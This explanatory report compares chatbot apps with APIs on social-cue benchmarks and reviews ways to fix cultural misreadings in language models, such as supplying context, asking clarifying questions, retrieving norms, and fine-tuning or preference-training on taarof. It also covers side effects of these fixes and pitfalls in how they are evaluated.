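Most scores for reading social cues come from tests run through APIs, while most people use a chatbot app. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a comparison of the two. Between March and May, they sent identical questions, five times each, to the APIs and web apps of seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine benchmarks, the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average and gave less consistent results on repeated questions.

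Some differences were much larger than the average on the one test of interpersonal judgement, which used 100 of the paired conflicts from *ELEPHANT*. The score was the share of pairs in which the system did not side with both people. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the app than through the API, the largest gap in the study, and the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points lower. Klem and Peters found gaps in the same direction for most of their systems.

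The systems also ranked differently in the app than through the API. The correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.52 across benchmarks. Adding public copies of some apps' hidden instructions to the API requests barely reduced the absolute gap in accuracy, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not confirm that each app and API used the same version of a model, so version differences may explain part of the gap.

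Even these tests of the apps were simpler than normal use. The researchers started a new chat for every question, turned off memory and personalisation, and disabled web search or, for Gemini, asked the model not to use it. A real user may have told the assistant about her mother-in-law for months, which could help it read a new message or make it more likely to take her side. None of the nine benchmarks tested pronouns, kinship terms or ritual offers. Researchers would have to test the app itself to find out whether a model that chooses *tumi* through the API would write *apni* there.

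## Reducing misreadings and checking that the repair worked

A user can sometimes fix a misreading by adding half a sentence to the request, but other misreadings may require a developer to retrain the model. The table lists the main repairs, roughly from least to most effort, and the cause each one addresses.

| Repair | Cost | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| State the relationship and place | A few words from the user | The prompt leaves out facts that the answer depends on |
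| Have the model ask for them | One more turn | The user does not know which facts matter |
| Give worked examples | Writing them, and a longer prompt | The model has the knowledge but does not use it in its reply |
| Retrieve local knowledge | Building and checking a collection | The model never learned the custom |
| Retrain the model | Examples, computing and new tests | A common pattern outweighs the cues, or several causes combine |

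### Supplying the missing facts

*Delegating Before Learning* (2026) describes students asking AI to write professional emails to professors. The model writes as if to a generic professor, although the student may have known the recipient for years. Students cut the sentences that fitted worst, but cutting does not add the history the model lacked. *PersonaMail* (2026) lists facts about a relationship that shape a message's tone, including the type of relationship and the people's familiarity, status, age and culture. Adding "She has supervised me for four years and we use first names" to the prompt would cover several of these.

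Naming the country in the prompt also helps. When Arif and colleagues did this, the share of free-text advice that matched the local custom rose from 44% to 58% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 40% to 63% for Gemma 3 12B and from 52% to 75% for Qwen 3.5 27B. Stating the custom as well raised all three above 92%, but a user who already knows the custom has little need for the advice. Writing in the local language is another easy option, though it helped much less with the everyday norms that Eriksson and colleagues tested than with *taarof*.

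Models do not always use the facts they have. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026), a user gives hints about where they live, such as buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac, and then asks what temperature a picture shows. After one hint, the best model in each family could name the country about 80% of the time, but it used the local unit much less often. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap for the larger ones.

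That instruction may not work for relationships. GPT-4o did worse on the film dialogues in SCRIPTS when it first guessed the speakers' age and gender. Knowing the speakers' age and gender still leaves many possible relationships, whereas knowing a person's country is nearly always enough to decide whether to use Celsius.

### When to ask

A model that asks about everything would be tiresome. A simple rule is to ask when

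p × L > c

where p is the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, L is the harm a wrong guess would do, and c is the trouble of answering the question. Suppose answering costs 1 unit of trouble and the model has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the wrong pronoun in a letter to a mother-in-law would do 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 2, so the model should ask. If the wrong unit in a recipe would do 2 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.2, so it should answer.

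The rule assumes that the user knows the answer. A traveller in Tehran can tell the model where he is, but not whether the driver means the offer. In the unclear cases that Yuan and colleagues studied, the missing fact was usually something only another person knew, so asking the user would not have settled the matter. The model could suggest a way to find out, or the user could ask a colleague, since people and models tend to make different mistakes. There is little direct evidence on how often models ask about relationships or places, or how much asking improves their replies.

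### Retrieving rules or writing them first

Retrieval means searching a collection of texts and adding the closest matches to the prompt. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with having a second model write down the relevant norms before the first one answers. Qwen3.5-4B wrote all the replies. The table shows how many replies to each of two question sets contained at least one norm that matched the official answer.

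| Help given to Qwen3.5-4B | SafeWorld | CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 81.3% |
| Three norms found by keyword search | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| Norms written by Qwen3.5-9B | 72.7% | 67.7% |
| Norms written by Qwen3.5-9B after training | 76.8% | 81.6% |

The retrieved norms did not help on either set. This may be due more to the collection than to retrieval itself, because the collection held only about 2,000 statements and the closest match could concern a different situation. Retrieving a false norm could also mislead a model, since Arif and colleagues found that their models nearly always believed a false custom that the prompt attributed to a guide.

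On SafeWorld, most of the gain came from asking a larger model for the norms, before any training. When two people scored 200 of the replies, the trained norm writer reached 73%, and the untrained one reached 75% with three worked examples. They checked the replies against a written norm, so their scores do not show whether someone from the country would approve. The measure also rewards mentioning a norm and does not test situations where the norm is irrelevant.

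### Retraining Llama 3 on *taarof*

Gohari Sadr and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B on 345 of their scenes and tested it on the other 105. They kept all variations of a scene in the same set, so that no test scene would be a near copy of a training scene. They collected replies from five models, added replies written by GPT-4, and labelled each one appropriate or inappropriate. They used the resulting 532 examples in two separate methods.

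Supervised fine-tuning works like the original training, but on chosen replies:

1. The model receives a scene and an appropriate reply.
2. The training program adjusts the model to make each successive token of that reply more probable.
3. It goes through all the examples ten times.

Direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, also uses the bad replies:

1. The model receives a scene with one appropriate and one inappropriate reply.
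2. The program compares the probability of each reply with its probability under the original model.
3. It adjusts the model to favour the appropriate reply more strongly than the original did, and goes through the examples three times.

The quantity that preference training reduces is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is a reply's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, β controls how strongly differences between the two count, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, doubling the probability of the good reply and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss to 0.22. The bad replies are useful when the problem is a model's habit, such as thanking a host and accepting at once, because they include that habit.

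The table shows how many test scenes the model got right. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | *Taarof* expected (78 scenes) | Plain answer expected (27 scenes) | All 105 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 (37.2%) | 17 (63.0%) | 46 (43.8%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46 (59.0%) | 21 (77.8%) | 67 (63.8%) |
| Preference training | 62 (79.5%) | 19 (70.4%) | 81 (77.1%) |

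The paper's summary reports improvements of "21.8% and 42.3%". These are percentage-point gains on the scenes that call for *taarof*. The relative gains are 59% and 114%.

With 12 worked examples in its prompt, the model scored 57.6% on the same kind of scene, getting one fewer right than it did after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training was clearly better than both. The paper gives no score for the prompt on plain scenes.

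Neither method seems to have made the model perform the ritual everywhere, because its score also rose on scenes that don't call for it. But there are only 27 of those scenes, probably drawn from nine original situations, which is too few to rule out some harm. The whole benchmark is also set in Iran, so it can't show whether the retrained model would wrongly decline offers from people in other cultures. On the correction that adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, the original model scored about 0, the fine-tuned one 37 and the preference-trained one 50. Native speakers scored 73, but on a different selection of scenes.

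After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 93.5% on the *taarof* scenes it had trained on but 59.0% on new ones, so it had learned much that was specific to the training scenes. The new scenes also cover the same kinds of ritual as the training scenes. A harder test would leave one kind, such as compliments, out of training and then test the model on it.

GPT-4 wrote the variations and many of the training replies, and it also graded the results, so a model trained this way may partly learn what GPT-4 accepts. Native speakers might well have marked down two replies that the paper presents as successes. In one, set at a cinema, the preference-trained model insisted on paying for popcorn because its friend was "a guest in our home". In the other, the fine-tuned model played a parent whose hands were too full to help a child on playground equipment. It declined a friend's help and added,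 "I'm sure she'll be fine for a little while."

### Adapting during a conversation

*Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model's replies to the other speaker's style without retraining it. The method, DyCAC, has four steps at each turn:

1. The model notes the facts, the other person's apparent intentions and feelings, and signs of their communication style.
2. It picks several countries whose typical style seems to fit. Each country has six scores from Hofstede's database, including power distance and individualism.
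3. It calculates a weighted average of those scores and blends it with a direct estimate of the speaker's style. Meanwhile, it updates a memory of what the person seems to believe and want.
4. It plans a reply and words it to suit the blended scores. For high power distance, for instance, it phrases demands as suggestions.

A country's weight depends on π, how plausible it is that the speaker comes from there, and ℓ, how natural the remark would sound from someone who does:

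weight = π × ℓ / (sum of π × ℓ over all the countries)

Suppose country A has a power distance of 40, with π = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.5, and country B has a power distance of 80, with π = 0.4 and ℓ = 0.75. Both products πℓ are 0.30, so the countries get equal weight and the average is 60. If the direct estimate is 30 and gets half the weight, the final score is 45, which corresponds to ordinary politeness.

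Dai and colleagues tested this on SOTOPIA, where models role-play characters with social goals and GPT-4o scores the conversations. DyCAC raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 3.56 to 3.80. The best rival methods reached 3.72 without training and 3.75 with it. SOTOPIA measures general social skill, so the researchers also used CEDAR, which tests whether models can identify the emotion a situation would cause in a particular culture. The table shows the percentage of correct CEDAR answers for each method, including CulturalDebate, in which two models discuss a case before answering.

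| Model and material | No method | CulturalDebate | DyCAC, one country | DyCAC, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, text | 31.4 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, text and pictures | 30.0 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, text | 37.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, text and pictures | 31.5 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 37.4 |

The method helped, but a version using only the best-fitting country achieved most of the gain. The evidence for mixing countries is therefore weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole.

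In 70% of the SOTOPIA conversations, the leading country changed more than twice. Nobody changes culture that often in one conversation, so the country scores seem mainly to describe tone. In one example, a speaker facing a prison sentence appeals to self-interest, and the method gives more weight to profiles like that of the United States. This weighting relies on the model's assumptions about how Americans talk, and the tests on 90 societies gave little reason to trust such assumptions. No native speakers judged the replies, so it is unclear whether people would find them better suited to their culture.

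### When a repair goes too far

A model that has learned a custom may start to apply it where it doesn't hold. He et al. check for this by changing the country in an example. A green hat is a bad gift for a Chinese man but fine for a Saudi, so a model that rejects both is applying the Chinese custom too broadly. Even without retraining, GPT-4o mini wrongly objected to about 20% of such harmless cases in English.

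Training can make this worse. When the researchers trained a Qwen3 model only on requests with a hidden taboo, its violations fell from 67.5% to 22.0%, but its accuracy on direct questions about taboos also fell, from 75.6% to 69.0%. They attribute the drop to the model overreacting to sensitive words, and added questions based on the World Values Survey to counter it. After the mixed training, models respected taboos they knew much more often. But the main results do not include the harmless cases, so they do not directly show that the overreaction went away.

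Arif and colleagues found a different side effect. Training Llama on each country's customs improved its ordinary advice but made it more likely to accept false claims. When the prompt contained a false claim, it gave the right answer only 5.7% of the time, down from 17.3%. Adding false claims and their corrections to the training raised this to 85.4%, but Llama then did worse when the prompt stated a true custom (86.9%, down from 93.3%). They also report that this training made models less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scene. If an Indonesian host says "Please open it now", such a model might still tell the guest to put the present aside.

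*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make the mistake of treating a person as the average of their country. It uses 60 invented users from six cultures, who follow some of their culture's norms and avoid others. The model sees a user's earlier conversations and then answers a health question. One score covers the norms the user follows, and another covers those the user avoids.

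When given the earlier conversations, DeepSeek-R1 suited its advice to 4.4% of the norms that users followed (F) and 46.0% of those they avoided (A). When the prompt stated each user's preferences outright, F rose to 23.7% but A fell to 27.7%. The benchmark combines the two rates as a harmonic mean, 2FA / (F + A), which penalises a model for doing well on only one of them. This score tripled from 0.08 to 0.26, which hid the fall in A. The grading is rough, since the AI grader agreed with two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time.

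A repair can look successful when it has done harm. In an invented example, researchers retrain a model to decline offers at first and test it on 100 new scenes.

| Type of scene | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The ritual applies (70) | 28 right (40%) | 56 right (80%) |
| The ritual does not apply (20) | 18 right (90%) | 9 right (45%) |
| The person has said they dislike the ritual (10) | 9 right (90%) | 3 right (30%) |
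| All scenes (100) | 55% | 68% |

The overall score rises by 13 points because most of the scenes call for the ritual, and accuracy on those rises from 40% to 80%. On the other 30 scenes, accuracy falls from 90% to 40%. The corrected score drops from 30 (40 + 90 − 100) to 20 (80 + 40 − 100), so the model responds less to the cues than before.

Researchers should also count the scenes where the answer changed, because gains can cancel losses. Suppose 17 of the 30 scenes went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.07% of the time.

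### Adopting a norm, explaining it or asking

Researchers disagree about what a model should do once it knows the local norm. Miao and colleagues want models to choose the words the user will understand best. That principle supports giving a French user the temperature in Celsius, an example they chose because units are standard within a country. For other matters, they warn that adapting to a user's culture can reinforce stereotypes and fail people who belong to two cultures. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained a model to perform *taarof* itself, but they argue that users should control such adaptation and that developers should not base it on demographic guesses.

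When a model explains the norm, the user can decide how to act. A traveller can learn that the driver probably expects payment, and that insisting politely is the usual response, without the model following Iranian etiquette towards him. But an explanation is a poor substitute for a draft when the user needs one. A user writing to her professor in Dhaka needs the message itself to use the formal pronoun *apni*.

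Current tests reward conflicting behavior. Arif and colleagues instructed graders not to give full marks to advice that only suggests watching others or asking someone, unless that is itself the custom. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, marked replies down for giving advice that assumed one reading. Training a model to do well on the first test could therefore make it do worse on the second.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the choice depends on the task. A message to someone else should follow the reader's norms, unless the user wants otherwise. Advice should explain the norm and recommend an action, while allowing for people who don't follow the norm. The model should ask first when a fact the user knows would change the answer. This may be necessary even for questions that name no country. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) puts such questions to separate groups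 of annotators for China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which makes sense only if a good answer in one country may not be good in another.
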